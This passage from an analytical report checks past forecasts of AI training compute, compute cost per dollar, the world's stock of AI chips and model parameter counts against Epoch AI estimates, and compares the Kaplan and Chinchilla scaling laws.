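| Rent of $2 an hour, 40% utilization | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 times too high | about right |
| Whole purchase price charged to one 90-day run, 40% utilization | 10¹⁷ | 37 times too high | 7 times too high |

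The last method overstates the cost, because the developer still has the chips after 90 days. The other methods are all in use, and they can give considerably different costs for the same run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* priced runs from the trend for all GPUs and put the most expensive one, for Google's mathematical model Minerva, at $3.27 million. One tournament team thought that PaLM, which Google developed into Minerva, had cost roughly $10 million.

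Cotra's figure was meant for real training runs and included utilization, so completed runs are the fairer test of it. The superforecasters were asked about the retail price of processors, and the 2023 assessment of their answer to that question still holds. Their figure is nevertheless a good input for Cotra's model, because two biases offset each other. They started from outdated chips, which made the figure too low, but the question left out idle time and the cost of everything around the processor, which made it too high.

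The next table compares several training runs, because a single run is weak evidence. The costs it gives for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are amortized. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used this method alongside cloud rental prices. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI, except the one for GPT-4.5, which comes from *Slowdown After 2028*.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | FLOP per dollar |
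| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $4.6 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4 | trained 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-4.5 | trained 2024 | perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | about $400 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | 10¹⁸ |

Epoch AI based its estimates of Grok 4's compute and chip-hours largely on vague public statements by xAI, and calculated the cost from the chip-hours. If xAI used more chips or ran them for longer than Epoch AI assumed, the estimates of compute and cost would both be too low, but the estimate of computation per dollar would be less affected than either.

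Cotra's original path started close to what OpenAI got for GPT-3, but it was about three times too low by 2022 and still 2.5 times too low in 2025. Her revised path is too high. It gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2022, three times what GPT-4 implies, and its value for 2025 is almost four times what Grok 4 implies. In both versions the error changes little between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so her growth rate was fairly accurate over those years, but the level was wrong.

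The revised path seems to be too high mostly because it assumes a discount for large companies. Epoch AI got the same median cost for Grok 4 from rental prices as from the amortized price of the hardware, so xAI apparently didn't cut its costs by a factor of two or three by owning its chips. Without the discount, Cotra's forecast for 2025 would have been 1.5 × 10¹⁸, or 1.5 times too high. The rents in Epoch's estimate may already have included a discount, though. Google also got three times as much computation per dollar for Gemini Ultra, which it trained on chips of its own design, as OpenAI had for GPT-4, which suggests that some companies do get much better prices.

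### The training runs implied by the forecasts

Multiplying each forecast of FLOP per dollar by the matching forecast of spending gives the size of the largest run.

| Forecast | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Implied run (FLOP) | Largest run with an estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 price, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 times too low |
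| Cotra, 2022 price, for 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | about 8 times too high |
| Superforecasters, end of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4.5, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | 12 times too low |

Cotra's original forecast is the most accurate of the three, and well within the uncertainty of the estimate for Grok 4, but this is because two errors cancel. She expected the largest run to cost about twice as much as Grok 4 did, and each dollar to buy less than half as much computation.

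Her 2022 correction of one of those errors overshot, so both inputs were now too high. By then she was less confident of a $1 billion training run. Her conservative figure of $300 million, at the revised price, gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

The superforecasters underestimated spending, and no other error offset this. The training run their forecasts imply for the end of 2024 is barely larger than GPT-4's and half the size of Gemini Ultra's, though both models existed a year before the deadline. Even their 95th percentile for spending, $70 million, multiplied by the top of their range for FLOP per dollar, gives only 10²⁶ FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and xAI trained Grok 3 in 2024, each on about 100,000 H100s and possibly with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

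Cotra's close match for 2025 also depends on the year chosen for the comparison. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, which at her original price of computation would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times as much as GPT-3 used. Her forecast then rises 200-fold by 2025, while the known record rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so the two met at about the date of the check.

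### The end of OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 forecast had compute doubling every 3.4 months, which is growth by a factor of 11.5 each year. The trend line ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of late 2017, at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 used nearly 300 times less. By the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, the trend would have reached about 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 50,000 times Grok 4's training compute. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, such a run would cost about $26 trillion, most of a year's US GDP.

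Rising spending had driven the trend. *On AI and Compute* repeats Carey's observation that computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used by the largest projects. Companies could sustain the trend only by raising their budgets almost as fast as their compute grew.

The choice of models also made the line too steep. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, treats AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers, because DeepMind used most of their computation to simulate games for training data. Excluding them, Epoch AI found that training compute for models among the ten largest at their release had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9), more slowly than before; including them lowers the figure to 3.3. Epoch AI recommends a factor of four to five a year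 as the best summary across several groups of models, which means a doubling every five to six months.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments grew quickly because they were small compared with the hardware available, and that growth slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because researchers then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

Starting from GPT-3's training compute and multiplying by four each year gives 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ when Google announced Gemini Ultra. The estimates for those models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. A forecaster in 2020 would have found it hard to choose that growth rate. Using data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models in general and 6.9 for the largest ones. The rate of about four lies between these, but projections based on the two differ by a factor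 of almost 50 after five years.

The other forecasts all implied growth rates that were too low. Cotra's inputs give growth of about 2.9 times a year up to 2025 and 1.9 times a year after that, because she expected spending to start doubling only every two years. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years and computation per dollar every 4.1 years, which combine to growth of 1.3 times a year. Davidson was closest. He put past growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from spending and 0.1 from cheaper computation, or a factor of four a year in total.

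But Davidson may have divided that growth wrongly between spending and computation per dollar. If compute grew 4.2 times a year and the cost of leading runs only 2.4 times, as Cottier and colleagues found, computation per dollar must have grown about 1.75 times a year, doubling every 15 months. That is much faster than Cotra's 2.5 years. If costs grew 3.1 times a year, the upper end of the confidence interval, the doubling time would be a little over two years. Some of the extra growth probably came from one-time gains, such as specialized circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. The table of completed runs fits this explanation, since computation per dollar rose sharply between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and more slowly from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

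### Longer runs and larger clusters

The growth in training compute can also be divided into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* attributes about 40% of the growth for the ten largest models to the number of chips, and 48% for the five largest. It leaves out utilization, which has changed too little to matter much.

Teams in the persuasion tournament argued that training runs longer than a few months would be unwise, and that this might cap the cost of a single experiment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. It attributes a third of the 4.8-fold annual growth in compute since 2020 to longer runs, although a factor of 1.4 would account for only about a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute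 would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Epoch AI considers training runs much longer than a year unlikely because chips and algorithms keep improving, which means a developer with a fixed deadline can do better by starting a shorter run later, on newer hardware. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model behind this argument and found two of its assumptions false. The paper's author thinks developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold.

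### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Until 2025, each numbered GPT model had used much more computation than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at about a hundredfold, which would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because it had shifted its effort to a later stage of training and a smaller model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had been alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

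Forecasters had assumed that a company's newest model would come from its largest training run. GPT-5 did not, which shows that a company can now improve its best model while using less training compute. It doesn't show that the largest runs had stopped growing, since xAI had released Grok 4, which was trained with more compute, a month earlier.

It is unclear how fast the largest training runs have grown since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or companies have trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their size. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably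 not repeat GPT-5's decrease in training compute. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI's summary from that month lists no run larger than Grok 4.

The hardware for such a run was expected to exist by 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that year, enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Cotra's revised price, her $1 billion would buy almost exactly that much computation in 2025. At the price xAI paid for Grok 4's computation, the run would cost about $4 billion, although newer chips should make it cheaper.

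## The world's stock of AI chips

The largest training run takes up a small part of the world's AI chips for a few months. The rest are used to run finished models, test research ideas and train smaller systems. The total stock therefore limits how many AI systems can work at once and how much research developers can do, and neither limit can be worked out from the size of the largest run. For example, if one AI worker needed ten chips around the clock, 16 million chips could run at most 1.6 million workers, however capable they were.

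The stock is the number of chips in existence. When sales grow quickly, most of the stock is new. For example, if sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the chips ever sold.

AI chips, or accelerators, are designed for AI computation. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. They are a small part of the semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and ordinary servers, so a forecast for the whole industry can be right even when one for accelerators is badly wrong.

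### Davidson's growth rates

The interactive version of Davidson's 2023 model calculates spending on the largest training run from world output, the share of output that goes to computing hardware, and the share of that hardware's computation that goes to the largest run. Before wake-up, these grow by 3%, 19% and about 55% a year:

1.03 × 1.19 ≈ 1.23 (all spending on computing hardware)

1.23 × 1.55 ≈ 1.9 (spending on the largest run)

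Total spending on hardware thus grows 23% a year, and spending on the largest training run grows 90% a year, doubling about every 13 months. Davidson capped the largest run's share at 10% of all computation, and it reaches that cap around 2029. After that, spending on the run can grow only as fast as total spending, which doubles every 3.4 years, unless wake-up has sped up investment.

With these settings, the world's total computation grows slowly, and developers get larger training runs mainly by concentrating more of it in a single project. The settings are also more cautious than the recent trend Davidson describes, in which spending on the largest runs roughly tripled each year.

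### The stock since 2022

No one has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 large clusters and estimated that they held only 10–20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI instead estimates the total from chip companies' sales.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's revenue from data-center computing. It divides that revenue among chip models using comments from Nvidia's earnings reports, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. It then converts all the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. A TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

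The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through 2024. The total for 2025 is its own rounded figure.

| Year | Sold that year (H100-equivalents) | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million | |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | about 13 million | about 20 million | 2.9-fold |

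Growth in 2023 looks faster than it was because the total leaves out chips sold before 2022. The data also include only Nvidia and Google before 2024, and include Amazon, AMD and Huawei from that year on. Epoch AI thinks the other makers were too small before then to affect the growth rate much.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, which are based on indirect evidence. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

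Installation delays matter more. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months (range six to eight). Its later estimate separates the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, from the period since 2024, when growth has been about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

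The later rate is close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over the most recent year. At that rate, the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 would grow to about 43 million a year later. The capacity to run AI agents rose faster, by a factor of 4.6, because it also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. A count based on arithmetic speed therefore understates the growth in the number of AI systems that can work at once.

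Nvidia's accounts offer a partial check. The company reported data-center revenue of $15.0 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion for the next and $115.2 billion for the one after, a 7.7-fold rise in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Nvidia sold rose 12.4-fold from 2022 to 2024, calendar years that nearly match those fiscal years. The two figures are consistent if a dollar bought about 27% more computing power each year, and Epoch AI estimates the historical improvement at about 30%.

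Epoch AI derives its chip counts from the same revenue, so this check is not independent, but it does suggest that odd assumptions about prices didn't cause the growth in the estimates. Nvidia's disclosures of how many chips it shipped from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and from its successor, Blackwell, are stronger evidence. Epoch AI reports that they support its counts.

### Comparing the forecasts

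At the average prices Epoch AI assumes, buyers spent about $32 billion on accelerators in 2023, $108 billion in 2024 and $195 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure includes about $60 billion for the fourth quarter, based on Epoch AI's data on chip performance per dollar. Spending rose sixfold in two years. At Davidson's growth rate of 23% a year, it would have risen 1.5-fold, a factor of four too low.

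But Davidson's 23% applies to computing hardware in general. John Crox, who updated the model in early 2025, took that to mean spending on semiconductors, in which case the forecast was too high. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, worldwide chip sales rose 9%, from $574 billion in 2022 to $628 billion in 2024, while Davidson's rate implies a rise of 50%.

The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing capacity also differed from his projection. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If chips take one quarter to install, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents were operating in mid-2024, enough for 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and about 7 million in early 2025, enough for 9 × 10²⁸. GPT-4.5's estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1% of the mid-2024 annual capacity, and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ is about 0.6% of the early 2025 capacity.

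To reach 10% around 2029 by growing 55% a year, the share would have to be nearly 2% in 2025. The estimates for the two runs are too rough to establish that the share fell, but they don't suggest a rapid rise. Both runs would be an even smaller share of all the world's computing hardware, which includes more than accelerators.

Davidson's forecast for spending on the largest training run was nevertheless fairly close. He predicted growth of 1.9 times a year, and the observed rate was 2.4. His 55% figure combined two changes, with manufacturers making more accelerators and fewer other chips, and developers putting more of those accelerators into one run. The first change happened much faster than he assumed, and there is little evidence of the second. A higher value for the combined share would correct his forecast of the largest run, but it would still be a poor guide to how many chips are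 available for research and for running finished models.

The chip industry's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia expected to ship about 550,000 H100s that year and planned to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. In June 2023, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, forecast that the accelerator market would grow from about $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027. By December it had raised those figures to $45 billion and $400 billion. To compare AMD's forecasts with the outcome in 2025, the table assumes steady growth between 2023 and 2027.

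| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Estimate from Epoch AI's data | Forecast against estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's plans, August 2023 | H100s sold in 2023 | 550,000 | 890,000 | 1.6 times too low |
| Nvidia's plans, August 2023 | H100s sold in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including the similar H200 | 1.3–1.8 times too low |
| AMD, June 2023 | Accelerator market in 2025 | $67 billion | $195 billion | 2.9 times too low |
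| AMD, December 2023 | Accelerator market in 2025 | $134 billion | $195 billion | 1.5 times too low |

AMD's December forecast looks more accurate than it should because it started from a high figure for 2023. That figure was $45 billion, well above the $32 billion calculated from Epoch AI's prices, probably because AMD defined the market more broadly. The forecast implied threefold growth from 2023 to 2025, but the market grew sixfold, so the forecast growth was too low by a factor of two. AMD was selling accelerators and had an incentive to make the market sound large.

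### Factories, packaging and memory

When Crox updated Davidson's model, he raised only the growth rate of the share of computation used for training. He did not change total spending on semiconductors because he argued that the AI boom had not yet meaningfully increased semiconductor production. Raising the growth of that spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year made the model's transition to full automation only about four months faster.

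He was right about chip factories. In mid-2024, the industry association SEMI expected the world's chip factory capacity to grow 6% that year and 7% in 2025, and capacity for the most advanced chips to grow 13% and 17%. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 3.8 million AI chips in 2024, three times as many as in 2023. New factories take years to build, so most of the extra production must have used capacity that companies had built or planned before the boom and could have used for other chips.

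In 2025, growth came mostly from more powerful chips instead. In the first three quarters, Nvidia sold only 25% more AI chips than a year earlier, but their combined computing power was 2.9 times as great. Each of its Blackwell chips contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, while the previous generation had one. Counting dies, Nvidia's output doubled, and the average speed of each die rose by about 40%. Demand for advanced manufacturing therefore kept growing much faster than factory capacity.

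An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the dies, and advanced packaging to join everything together. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, not the supply of dies, had been the bottlenecks in 2025. Crox's claim is weaker for packaging, where companies built a lot of new capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, said it would more than double its AI chip packaging capacity in 2024 and double it again in 2025.

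Memory makers could convert existing production lines to HBM, but each conversion removes more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM. According to Micron, one of the three main producers, HBM takes about three times as much silicon as standard memory for the same number of bits. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI.

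Different AI chips also compete for the same production lines. IFP, an American policy institute, cites reports that Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips to meet demand in the United States. It argues that making 250,000 H200s for China had probably left fewer chips for American buyers. Tight supply has also raised rental prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year.

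Manufacturers moved capacity from other chips to AI chips, which allowed the stock to grow much faster than the industry, but this can't continue indefinitely. As accelerators take a larger share of advanced production, their growth depends more on new factories. Davidson's 10% cap limits the share of the world's computation that one training run can use, but not the share of the chip industry that can switch to AI, which has mattered more so far.

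### Who holds the chips

The five largest hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that Google held the most because it has its own TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta held about 2.3 million.

OpenAI rents most of its chips. Epoch AI estimates from the company's disclosures about its data centers that OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million by then, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire first large data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

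Governments and universities now hold a much smaller share of AI computing power than they did in 2019. In the clusters covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The figure for China is uncertain because American export controls have encouraged smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips, but China would still have far less than the American hyperscalers.

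## The number of parameters in a model

How many AI systems a stock of chips can run depends partly on how large each system is. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters. In a simple neural network each parameter is a multiplier: the model multiplies an incoming number by it and adds the result to a running total. A language model does this for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes, which comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about three times as much, because the training program must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Hence:

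training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Before 2022, many people treated parameter count as the measure of progress in language models. Developers published it, and it tracked training compute well because they all used similar amounts of text. With the same amount of text, a model with twice the parameters takes twice the compute to train. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest models of the time. GPT-3, Jurassic (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) each trained on 300 billion tokens of text, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) trained on 270 billion.

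### The scaling law of 2020

Researchers at OpenAI also found that larger models performed better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, or how badly they predicted the next token. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough text and training time.

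With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so each budget has a best model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that this size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the amount of training text as the 0.27 power. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The researchers concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Because larger models learned more from each token, training a very large one and stopping early reached the same loss with 65% less compute than training a smaller one almost to the end of its improvement.

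The paper also gives a limit to its rule. At around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the predicted loss would be lower than the slowly growing amount of training text could support. Kaplan and colleagues thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and expected their laws to fail at that point or earlier. GPT-3, which OpenAI released four months later, already used about a third of that compute.

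### Cotra's brain-sized model

Cotra instead started from the brain, assuming in her neural network anchors that a transformative model performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for a human brain. To convert this into parameters, she noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speed, since people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. These ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

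She then assumed, relying heavily on Kaplan and colleagues, that the number of training examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 would need only about 390 times as much data. This was more cautious than Kaplan and colleagues' rule for using compute efficiently, under which data grows only as the 0.37 power of model size. It was closer to their finding that data must grow as the 0.74 power to keep a model from overfitting, or learning quirks of its training text that don't hold elsewhere.

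Her median values imply about 10¹³ training examples. If each example lasts one subjective second, it contains three or four words, according to the passage of her report that Epoch AI quotes. That is about five tokens, so the training set would be about 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or one for every six parameters.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Using three methods, they estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, and the best number of tokens as compute raised to a power between 0.50 and 0.54. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold.

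"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would outperform Gopher with the same training compute. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

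One of the three estimates uses a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The A term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the B term from having too little text. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that with both exponents at 0.35, the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

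Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier study's very different exponent on its learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for long and short runs, which made the short runs look worse than they could have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offered another explanation, which was that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters. These turn tokens into numbers and make up much of a small model. The paper used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had trained, left out the embedding parameters as they had, and got an exponent close to 0.73. The original measurement was therefore roughly right for small models but a poor guide to large ones.

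The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that developers needed more text. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that ratio nearly optimal for a different collection of text. But *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula that combines features of both earlier laws, and for the largest current training runs, the formula's optimal ratio differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of up to 100.

### What the two rules predict

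Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. That is about 1,590 times GPT-3's compute. Under the 2020 rule, the model should be 1,590^0.73, or about 217, times as large as GPT-3:

217 × 175 billion ≈ 38 trillion parameters

Dividing the compute by six times that number leaves only 2.2 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, there are 20 tokens per parameter, so compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N²:

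N = √(5 × 10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 2 trillion parameters

The training text is then about 41 trillion tokens. One rule gives a model 19 times as large as the other rule does, trained on one-nineteenth as much text.

Both answers depend on how one extrapolates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the 2020 result into a formula that gives about 110 trillion parameters for this run. The same formula gives about 510 billion for GPT-3, roughly three times its actual size. The lowest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three Chinchilla estimates leads to about 0.9 trillion parameters and 93 trillion tokens.

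The leading companies now seldom publish their models' sizes, so the best comparison is with models whose developers disclose them. The table applies both rules to the compute each model used.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 rule, starting from GPT-3 | 20 tokens per parameter | Actual parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher (2021) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 270 billion | 69 billion | 280 billion |
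| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.3 × 10²³ | 320 billion | 78 billion | 8 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 970 billion | 170 billion | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 560 billion | 405 billion |

The 2020 rule gives almost exactly Gopher's size. By 2024, it gave sizes 14 times too large for Meta's largest Llama model and 40 times too large for its small one. The Chinchilla rule comes much closer for the larger Llama, but its size for the small one is still ten times too large. Its accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 depends on which parameters one counts.

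### Smaller models with more training

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterward, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A company that expects many users can save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

The next table shows the trade-off, using the loss formula with both exponents at 0.35. Each row describes a model with the same loss.

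| Parameters relative to the optimum | Training text | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 100 |
| 1/3 | 6 times | 2 times | 370 |
| 1/4 | 16 times | 4 times | 1,300 |

For the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, halving the model adds about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training and saves about 2 × 10¹² FLOP on each token in use. The savings match the extra training computation after about 61 trillion tokens, which would take two months if 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day. Shrinking the model further, from half the optimal size to a third, reduces total computation only after another 570 trillion tokens or so. Below about a seventh of the optimal size, the model could not reach the target loss with any amount of training text, because the loss from having too few parameters would exceed the target by itself.

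In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model 0.6 or 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more training compute. They noted that a smaller model is useful because it costs less to run. Developers can therefore vary a model's size considerably without wasting much compute, which makes size hard to forecast even for someone who knows the compute budget.

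They have used that freedom to make models smaller. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 per parameter. A formula in *Cerebras-GPT*, based on Chinchilla's results, gives a loss about 12% higher for a model with that ratio than for an optimal model with the same training compute. Because the ratio is far above ordinary ones, this is only a rough estimate of how much performance Meta gave up for a model that is cheap to run.

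### Models that use only some of their parameters

Chinchilla and GPT-3 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A sparse mixture-of-experts model has many interchangeable blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that selects a few of them for each token. The computation per token depends on the number of parameters the model uses for that token, called active parameters, while the memory the model needs depends on its total number of parameters.

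DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion in total and 32 billion active. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion in total and 41 billion active. Each model uses about 3% to 6% of its parameters for any one token. If DeepSeek-V3 had been dense, training it on the same text would have taken 18 times as much compute.

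According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek used three techniques to make the best open model of its time with about a tenth of the compute that Llama 3, the next best, took. One of the techniques was a set of changes to the mixture-of-experts design.

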